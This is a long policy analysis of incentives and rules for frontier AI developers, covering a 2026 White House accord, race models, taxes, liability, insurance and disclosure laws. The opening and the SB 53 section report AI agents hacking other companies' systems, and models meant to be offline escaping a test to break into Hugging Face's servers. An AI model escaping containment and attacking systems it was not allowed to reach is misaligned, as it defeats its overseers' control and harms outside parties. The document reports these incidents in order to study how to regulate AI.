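President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the latest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The meeting came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

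The Accord is one page long. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of its text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
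2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast a company develops its models. The four layers also include nothing like the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high.

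Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. But Amodei, a signatory who had argued for slowing frontier development, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a lighter approach than Trump's June order for a voluntary government review of models before release.

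The Accord establishes no common external auditor and specifies no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can choose its own auditor and agree on what to examine. Evaluators who depend on fees from the companies they assess may have a conflict of interest, a problem *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also raises. The Accord does not require anyone to publish the results either. Without publication, customers cannot respond to a bad audit and rivals cannot check whether a company is keeping its word, so the Accord lacks two of the main ways a soft measure could influence a developer.

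It is too early to measure compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December 2026. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. These deadlines improve on the original text because they make a missed promise easier to notice.

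The Accord may also gain some legal weight without a new statute. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed. If most large developers hire outside auditors, a developer that does not may find its choice harder to defend after an accident.

### When a pledge works in a race

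Whether a pledge can restrain competing developers depends partly on incentives, and game theory can state the conditions precisely. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled two developers racing for a large prize, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a developer can play safe, which costs c and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. The two also share a small benefit, b, each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes the prize, B, and they split it if they tie. With probability p, a developer that has played unsafe throughout suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

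In the main example, s is 1.5, c is 1, b is 4 and B is 10,000. A safe developer needs about 100 rounds to finish, so the whole prize is worth 100 per round. Two safe developers each get half of that plus half of b, minus c, for a total of 51 per round. An unsafe developer finishes in two thirds of the time, so for it the whole prize is worth 150 per round. The table gives one developer's average payoff per round at four levels of risk, calculated from the model's formulas.

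| Chance of disaster (p) | Safe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 0.6, both developers would earn more if both played safe (51 each) than if both played unsafe (30.8 each). But each earns more by playing unsafe whatever the other does. If the other plays safe, playing unsafe earns 61.0 instead of 51, and if the other plays unsafe, it earns 30.8 instead of 0.6. At a risk of 0.2, this conflict doesn't arise, because two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones.

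The prize is so large that b and c hardly affect the general thresholds. Two safe developers each get half the prize, while two unsafe ones each get half at s times the rate if they avoid disaster. Safe play is collectively better when s(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

In the model, developers copy more successful competitors, and the strategy that tends to spread is the one that earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to play safe or unsafe. Safe play earns half the prize against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe play earns the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by s(1 − p). Safe play therefore spreads only when ½ > 1½ × s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, safe play is better for both developers when p is above about 0.33, but unsafe play takes over unless p is above about 0.78.

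Within this range, the payoffs imply that a believable pledge could be enough if the risk is above 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67. Above that level, a developer that is sure its rival will play safe does better by playing safe too. At a risk of 0.7, for example, it earns 51 by playing safe and 45.7 by playing unsafe. At 0.6, a developer can gain by cheating even if it trusts its rival completely, so a pledge alone is not enough.

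A regulator could instead punish all unsafe play. In the model, a sanction can cut the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to as low as 0.5, so that it falls behind a safe rival. That helps when p is 0.6. When p is 0.2, the same sanction pushes both developers into safe play and each earns 51 instead of 61.6, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator that knew p could avoid this by punishing unsafe play only above the lower threshold, but early in a technology's life nobody has the data to estimate p well. By the time the data exist, the technology may be too widespread to control.

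Their alternative is to let developers choose whether to make a binding pledge, and to punish only those who pledge and then play unsafe. The pledge takes effect only if both developers agree to it. The key strategy is the conditional pledger, who plays safe with another pledger, plays unsafe with anyone who refuses, and punishes cheats. When the risk p is 0.6, two conditional pledgers earn 51 each, minus a small cost for making the agreement. A developer that openly refuses faces unsafe play and earns 30.8, so pledging spreads. When p is 0.2, the refuser earns 61.6 and the pledgers only 51, so refusal spreads unpunished. The right behaviour emerges at both levels of risk without the regulator having to estimate p. Han (2022) compares the three regimes across many speeds and risks in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. Only the sanction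 for broken pledges reduces unsafe play in the middle range without suppressing it at low risk.

The result depends on punishment being effective without slowing the punisher much. In one version, the developer that kept its word punishes the cheat but also slows itself down. When it loses 0.3 of its speed, cheats do badly. When its slowdown is as large as the penalty, some developers make false pledges and get away with it. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results.

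None of the pledges described above meets these conditions. A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty, and its duties do not depend on whether Microsoft or anyone else signs. The model is better evidence for a voluntary contract with real penalties for breach than for an ordinary pledge. Such a contract would restrict developers less than a mandate, since they could stay out, but it would not be a soft measure for those who joined.

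The model is also limited to two developers, although Han and colleagues expect the same pattern with more, and it assumes a short race in which the final prize outweighs all earlier earnings. Its most doubtful assumption, for AI, is that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers together earn about 21 more per round than two safe ones. If their risk-taking imposed an expected loss of more than 21 per round on outsiders, society as a whole would be better off if both developers played safe, and punishing all risk-taking would no longer count as over-regulation. The hacking model fits this description, since most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

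### When one developer's haste endangers all of them

In Han's model, a developer that refuses to pledge can be left to bear its own risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes instead that a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what every developer has at stake. Gan also models the speed of development. Three developers divide their compute between serving customers, making models more capable and safety research. They pass through a takeoff period that runs from the first model able to automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower development leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate before models become very capable, but it also means more months of exposure to risk at each level of capability. In Gan's main scenario, the first effect is larger.

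When the developers race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all developers to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is about 6%. If the rule also required them to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the probability would fall to 4.1%.

These numbers are illustrative, and some are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research. Gan then set the intensity of competition so that they would choose that share. The model therefore cannot show that a race would take 18 months or have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, only what would follow if it did.

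The reasoning depends on how much safety a developer demands in exchange for one more month of delay. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period. For a racing developer, the required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers (here 3), r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future (0.25%), π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (0.5), and κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize (0.075). The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by about 8.3%.

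Under a common rule the requirement is only r, or 0.25%. When all developers slow down together, none falls behind, so the second term disappears. The first term shrinks because a common rule is based on the whole hazard, whereas a racing developer counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.

The Accord changes none of these quantities. A developer that sets up all four layers of controls and audits still gains as much as before from arriving first, so in Gan's model it goes just as fast. The audits could lead companies to do more safety research, which would help somewhat. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The drop would be larger if developers did not respond by raising the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 75%.

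A voluntary pledge on speed would do little better. If all three developers promised to keep to the common rule's pace, each would gain by breaking the promise, because at that pace a month of delay is worth far less than the 8.3% that a racing developer demands. If only one kept its word, its rivals would cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would then fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule achieves.

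This result depends on the assumptions. If the racing probability is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no intensity of competition makes developers choose the assumed research share. The common rule also nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06% of compute. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would reduce the probability only to 47%. The common rule maximises only the developers' payoffs, ignoring customers' losses from waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

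The claim about the Accord depends less on the numbers, because it follows from the form of the incentive. It assumes, perhaps wrongly, that audits have no direct effect on speed. A board committee that insists on fixing a problem before training continues would slow the company down, at least for a while. Gan's model leaves out the work of auditors and committees, so it cannot rule this out. But the company could fall behind its rivals, because the Accord does not guarantee that their committees would do the same.

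In Gan's model, disclosing capability findings can slow the race. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers delay publication and withhold some research. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publishing audit results would not slow the race, because they would not help a rival catch up.

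Congress could turn the four layers into law, as the Accord's text allows. On the Nuffield ladder that would be a large step up from a voluntary promise to a legal duty. The audits would probably become more reliable, since a company could no longer quietly drop them. In Gan's model the race would continue at the same speed, because the law would still let each developer choose how much compute to use on making its models more capable.

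## Taxes, subsidies, liability and insurance

A developer that releases the hacking model too early may lose customers after an attack, but most of the damage falls on other people. Economists call this an external cost because the decision-maker does not bear it. Writing the Accord's audits into law would not change who bears that cost. A charge, a payment or a liability rule can shift some of it to the developer, which then decides for itself how careful to be.

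Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would cause $10 billion of damage and the developer would bear $0.5 billion of it. Testing before release lowers the chance of an attack, but each month of testing costs the developer $100 million in lost profit. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Months of testing | Chance of attack | Cost of delay | Expected loss to developer | Expected loss to others | Developer's total without a charge | Developer's total with a charge |
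|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 50 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 6% | 100 | 30 | 570 | 130 | 700 |
| 2 | 4% | 200 | 20 | 380 | 220 | 600 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 300 | 17.5 | 332.5 | 317.5 | 650 |

Without a charge, the developer does best by releasing the model at once, even though two months of testing is best when everyone's losses are counted. If the government charges the developer the expected loss to others, the developer's total equals society's, so it tests for two months. Such a charge is called a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou.

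The legal economist Steven Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that the government does not need to know what delay costs the developer. If a month of delay really costs $300 million, one month of testing is best, and a developer facing the charge will choose it. A rule requiring two months would be too strict. But the government does have to put a price on the harm. If officials underestimate the loss to others by a factor of ten, the charge for immediate release falls to $95 million and the developer releases at once. An error of that size is quite possible for a kind of attack that has never happened.

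### Choosing between a price and a limit

Under a simpler charge, a developer would pay the same price for each week of testing it skips. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) implies that whether this works better than a legal minimum depends on how the costs and benefits of testing change with each additional week.

If officials knew all the costs and benefits, they could get the same result from either instrument. In practice, they have to guess what testing costs the developer. Each extra week of testing costs more and prevents less harm than the last, so marginal cost rises with slope C'' and marginal benefit falls with negative slope B''. Officials estimate the number of weeks at which the two are equal, then either require that number or set the price at the marginal cost they expect at that number.

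Suppose the true marginal cost is higher than they expected by an amount a. Under a legal minimum, the developer tests for the required time anyway. Under a price, it stops a/C'' weeks earlier, at the point where one more week costs exactly the price. The skipped weeks would have cost more than the price by a total of a²/(2C''), the area of a triangle with height a and base a/C''. They would also have brought benefits above the price, by a total of −B''a²/(2C''²). The result is the same if the true cost is lower than expected, except that the developer tests for longer. Averaging over all possible errors turns a² into the variance, and subtracting the lost benefit from the saving gives Weitzman's formula:

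advantage of a price = variance × (B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

With a variance of 4, a typical error is 2. If C'' is 1, the developer changes its testing by two weeks and saves 2. If B'' is −0.5, the lost benefit is 1, so the price has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1. If B'' is −3, the lost benefit is 6 and the advantage is 2 − 6 = −4, so a limit is better.

The formula favours limits when benefits change sharply around a threshold. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would be disastrous and extra ones would be useless, so ordering the flights is better than offering a price and hoping that enough airlines respond. The hacking model is similar if software owners need twelve weeks to make repairs, because eleven weeks would leave them exposed and a thirteenth would add little.

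However, a catastrophic threshold favours a limit most strongly when officials know roughly where it is. If they know only that repairs could take anywhere from 4 to 20 weeks, with every length equally likely, each extra week in that range has the same one-in-sixteen chance of completing them. The expected marginal benefit is then flat across the range, which favours a price.

Other features of frontier AI favour limits even without a known threshold:

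- **Nearly flat costs.** If C'' is only 0.1 and B'' is −0.5, the advantage of a price falls from +1 to −80, because a small error about cost changes the amount of testing enormously. Weitzman thinks cautious planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer a limit for this reason.
- **Few, similar developers.** A single price works well with many producers whose costs vary independently, because those that can take precautions cheaply take more of them. Frontier developers are few and use similar technology.
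- **Linked costs and benefits.** Delay may cost a developer most when its model is unusually capable, which may also be when testing matters most. A price then leads it to cut testing at the worst time. A covariance of 2 between marginal cost and marginal benefit would turn the +1 in the example into −1.

Despite Weitzman's result, Shavell maintains that corrective taxes have the informational advantage. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a tax. The charge in the table is a schedule that falls from $950 million to $570 million and then $380 million, while Weitzman compares a limit with a single price. Weitzman accepts that there is no principled reason to exclude schedules, but leaves them out because simple instructions are easier to draw up and follow. Any agency would find it hard to draw up a reliable schedule for a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

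### Liability for a catastrophe

Liability lets the government avoid setting a price in advance, because a court can measure the damage after it happens. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers adequate.

Negligence liability gives developers too little reason to hold back models that are dangerous even with good care. Suppose a court would accept two months of testing as reasonable care. A developer that tests for two months and releases its model earns $180 million after its own costs, including the cost of delay, and pays nothing towards the $380 million expected loss to others. Leaving aside what customers gain, the release makes society $200 million worse off. Strict liability would deter the release, provided the developer could pay the damages.

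*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four factors for choosing between liability and direct regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. If a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $500 million of it from its assets.

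Developers usually know more than officials about their own models. This favours liability, which lets developers choose the precautions. Their advantage is smaller for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because they have no past catastrophes to learn from. Security agencies may also know more than developers about who would misuse the hacking model and which systems are easiest to attack.

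The developer's limited ability to pay, however, strongly favors a charge before release over liability afterward. Halving the chance of catastrophe would save society $5 billion on average but the developer only $250 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A charge before release can still work. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm could pay a $10,000 charge but only a tenth of the damage. Similarly, the AI developer could pay a $10 billion charge but not $1 trillion in damages.

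Liability deters developers even less when they might not have to pay. Victims of a cyberattack may never identify the attacker, let alone prove which model helped. A developer that released open weights can argue that someone else removed the safeguards. If a developer expects victims to win only half the time, it would gain $125 million from halving the risk, instead of $250 million.

Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation when accidents are rare. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, notes that officials ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not harm occurs, while courts consider negligence only after harm. But there are so few frontier developers that inspecting all of them would cost very little compared with an expected loss of $10 billion.

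Liability alone is not enough for a catastrophe of this size, because the developer's limited ability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit outweigh the advantage of its better knowledge. Liability is still worth keeping for smaller harms. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combining liability with regulation generally works better than using either alone, because regulators make mistakes when they know too little and liability deters too little.

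Limited assets also complicate the choice between strict liability and negligence. Suppose the developer in the table has $3 billion in assets and an attack would bankrupt it. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $300 million with no testing, $280 million with one month and $320 million with two, so it tests for one month. Under negligence, meeting a two-month testing standard would protect it from damages and cost $220 million in all, so it tests for two months. Negligence loses this advantage when meeting the standard costs more than the developer expects to lose by ignoring it, which is about $500 million for a developer with $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of catastrophe.

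### Punitive damages before a disaster

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, starts from the fact that a company can't pay for the worst harms. In the magazine Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation for those deaths would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm is even greater.

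Weil proposes making developers pay for part of the catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million from the accident and $1 billion from the catastrophe. Adding $10 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million award for the accident would make the developer's expected payment $1.01 billion, equal to the total expected harm.

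US courts could not easily do this now. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. According to Harvard College, the proposal by February 2026 combined strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance matters because $10 billion in punitive damages could itself bankrupt a developer.

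The proposal also creates an incentive to prevent only the smaller accidents. By blocking clumsy attackers, a developer could cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 1% and reduce its expected payment from $1.01 billion to $101 million, while leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and would tie punitive damages closely to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. A court would then have to estimate how much preventing one harm reduces the risk of another that has never happened. Weil also concedes that liability is unlikely to deter catastrophes that come without near-misses.

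Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung reply that liability can do only a limited amount about frontier AI and should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability directly addresses the central problem, external cost. Weil is right about the problem, but the concession about near-misses supports the case for treating liability as a gap-filler. A developer could release a model that causes no small accidents before a catastrophe, leaving courts no earlier case in which to award damages.

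### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make a developer more or less careful. If an insurer can see how long the developer in the table tests its model, it can charge $950 million for immediate release and $380 million for release after two months, so the premium works like a corrective tax. If the insurer charges $500 million however long the developer tests, the developer releases at once, and the insurance pays the victims but does nothing to prevent the attack. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

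*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) looks for conditions under which insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the answer, though the article also covers failures. Insurers can inspect customers, refuse to cover careless ones, leave them to pay part of each loss, and fund safety research. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. By contrast, the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. The fund compensates victims, but a careful company pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one.

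Insurers can improve safety only where companies would otherwise be too careless. Trout thinks they can do more to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders than ordinary product faults, because customers already punish companies for bad products. Competition and overconfident founders also lead AI developers to neglect rare disasters. Trout is less worried about developers' ability to pay. On 2025 figures, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, though many start-ups could not. That comparison doesn't address Weil's point about much larger losses.

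Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory:

| Feature | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude many harms | Insurers may not exclude the named risks, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
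| Insurance from a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

Trout expects that under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for customers, charge too little and wait for losses before studying the risk. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. The required insurance would mainly cover harms that existing policies already cover.

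The narrow mandate would force someone to study catastrophic risk in advance. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer cover of several hundred million dollars, priced at 6 to 10% of that amount, but the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies provide joint cover if the developers did not. Either arrangement would probably leave a single insurer, which could pay to make its customers safer without the risk of losing them to a cheaper rival. But under a negligence rule, a single insurer could also gain by keeping the industry's safety standards low, since courts judge care largely by common practice. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

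Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that insurers will struggle to tell safe developers from dangerous ones, citing the record of cyber insurance. Trout answers that insurers can still demand particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, and can base premiums on crude signs of risk such as the size of a company's operations. Premiums based on such signs may discourage developers from releasing so many models, but they give developers no reason to test each model for longer. The case for the narrow mandate therefore depends heavily on inspections and conditions of coverage. The payout matters less because $2 billion would cover only 0.2% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

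The present market is far from this arrangement. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from existing policies that neither mention nor price it. Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Agents also change too fast for insurers to base premiums on past losses. Trout and colleagues suggest basing them on tests of current models instead, though they expect the most extreme risks to need a special mutual, a government backstop or something similar.

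### Subsidies, procurement and market incentives

A payment for caution can lead to the same amount of testing as a charge. Suppose the government pays the developer in the table a dollar for every dollar it cuts from the expected loss to others. With two months of testing, the developer would earn $570 million and bear costs of $220 million, including its own expected loss. Its gain of $350 million would be larger than from any other choice.

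But the payment also rewards the developer for having a dangerous model to test. If no customer wanted the model, the developer would lose no profit from the delay and would still receive $570 million for two months of testing, so companies might build risky models to collect the money. Paying for safety research avoids much of this problem, because the government can fund work on detecting or blocking attacks without paying more to companies that build dangerous models.

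Research subsidies can also fill a gap in the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them, but the provider captures only part of that value through its fees.

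For example, suppose $10 million of safety training would save five firms $4 million each. If the provider can recover only 40% of the $20 million saving through higher fees, it would get back $8 million, which is less than the training costs, so it does not do the training. A subsidy of a little over $2 million would change its decision. In Tsoy's model, the competing firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, probably because a firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals.

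Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises spending on safety, but that a strict one reduces the provider's profits and might drive it out of the market. Tsoy's model covers faults such as bad advice and toxic language, but not catastrophes. Providers probably underspend more on preventing catastrophes, because their customers would bear only a small share of the loss and would pay little extra to prevent it.

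Governments can also attach safety conditions to their own purchases. An agency could buy AI services only from developers that test every frontier model for two months before release. If the contract brings a developer $150 million in profit and the delay costs $200 million, the developer will turn the contract down. It would accept a one-month condition that costs $100 million. Several agencies buying together would have more influence. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private safety standards in their procurement rules, which would save each agency from writing its own. A condition that applies only to the models an agency buys is much weaker, since the developer could sell the agency a well-tested model and release the hacking model to everyone else.

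All these payments and charges require officials to tell careful developers from careless ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies how a regulator could do this when it can test a model but cannot examine its inner workings. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences that tie a developer's earnings to its test results. Suppose the fee is $10 million and a developer that passes can earn $15 million. A developer whose compliant model has a 90% chance of passing expects to earn $13.5 million, which is more than the fee, so it enters, while one whose non-compliant model has a 40% chance expects only $6 million and stays out.

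Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can keep out all non-compliant developers and retain all compliant ones only if no mixture of non-compliant models counts as compliant. Suppose the rule requires a model to refuse at least 60% of hacking requests in English and 60% in Chinese. One model refuses 90% in English and 40% in Chinese, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 65% in both languages and passes. Regulators often set several requirements at once, which makes such gaps likely. The scheme also relies on developers staying out when they expect to lose money on the licence, but a company willing to make losses for years to win a market may enter anyway.

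### How soon each incentive could take effect

Procurement conditions could work fastest, probably within months, because agencies can change the terms of new contracts without waiting for anyone to prove harm. But they influence only developers that want government contracts. Governments can start funding safety research as soon as they have the money and a grant programme, but useful results may take years.

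Liability law already applies, and a developer that fears a lawsuit may act before anyone is hurt. But the pressure is weak while nobody knows how courts will treat AI accidents, and a major case could take years to settle that. Weil's reforms would need new legislation or a marked change in how courts rule. Once in force, they could influence developers immediately, before any court awards punitive damages.

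A charge based on how dangerous a model is would need legislation in most countries, and tests reliable enough to survive a legal challenge. A flat charge on chips or computing power would be easier to measure but less closely tied to harm. Developers might begin to adjust once a charge looked likely to become law, though some would probably hurry to release their models before it took effect.

Insurance is likely to be the slowest of these measures. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions for AI agents by 2030 if they first build shared incident records, standards and ways of testing models. A government could order frontier developers to buy catastrophe cover sooner, but developers could not comply until someone was willing to sell it.

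## Legal duties, mandatory testing and bans

A developer facing a tax or an insurance premium can pay it and carry on. A mandate removes that option, but mandates vary widely in strictness. One law may only require a developer to publish its safety plan, while another bans a whole type of model. Officials generally need to know more to apply the stricter mandates.

| Duty | Example for the hacking model | What officials must know |
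|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Which developers and incidents the duty should cover |
| Assess risk | Estimate how much the model would help attackers | What a competent assessment includes |
| Accept outside testing | Give independent testers access before release | How to measure hacking ability |
| Obtain permission | Wait for an agency to approve the release | How much hacking ability is too much |
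| Stop | Withdraw the model, or never build it | Whether the danger outweighs all the model's uses |

The order is approximate, because an approval that arrives within a week may burden a developer less than an outside audit that takes six months.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. These large developers must publish a safety framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial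 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 responds to two risks. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives government bodies some power to verify it. Officials mostly check that a company has published its framework, follows it and reports what it should, without having to decide whether a model is safe.

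Lawmakers have to decide in advance which incidents developers must report, and the first big test of California's SB 53 went badly. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be offline during a test reached the internet and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The state said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Lawmakers had set the threshold with deaths and similarly grave outcomes in mind, and nobody died. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to cases where a developer loses control of a model, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI also wants the law strengthened, and has proposed requiring developers to monitor for serious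 incidents while they train and evaluate frontier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

A company can also disclose everything the law requires without telling officials much. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In thezvi's view, a company could game a risk report if it wanted to, and outsiders could at most notice.

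New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. As signed, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main duties are scheduled to begin on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. Illinois has a similar law.

### Risk assessment and outside testing

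The EU AI Act requires more than disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause widespread harm. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing such a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties.

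A duty to "assess and reduce" risk is hard to check, because experts may disagree about how much reduction is enough. The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, makes this easier by describing practical ways to meet the legal duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed it. Signing is voluntary, like the pledges of 2023 and 2024, and a developer that signs can point to the code as evidence of compliance. One that refuses gains very little freedom, because the law still applies and it has to prove compliance some other way.

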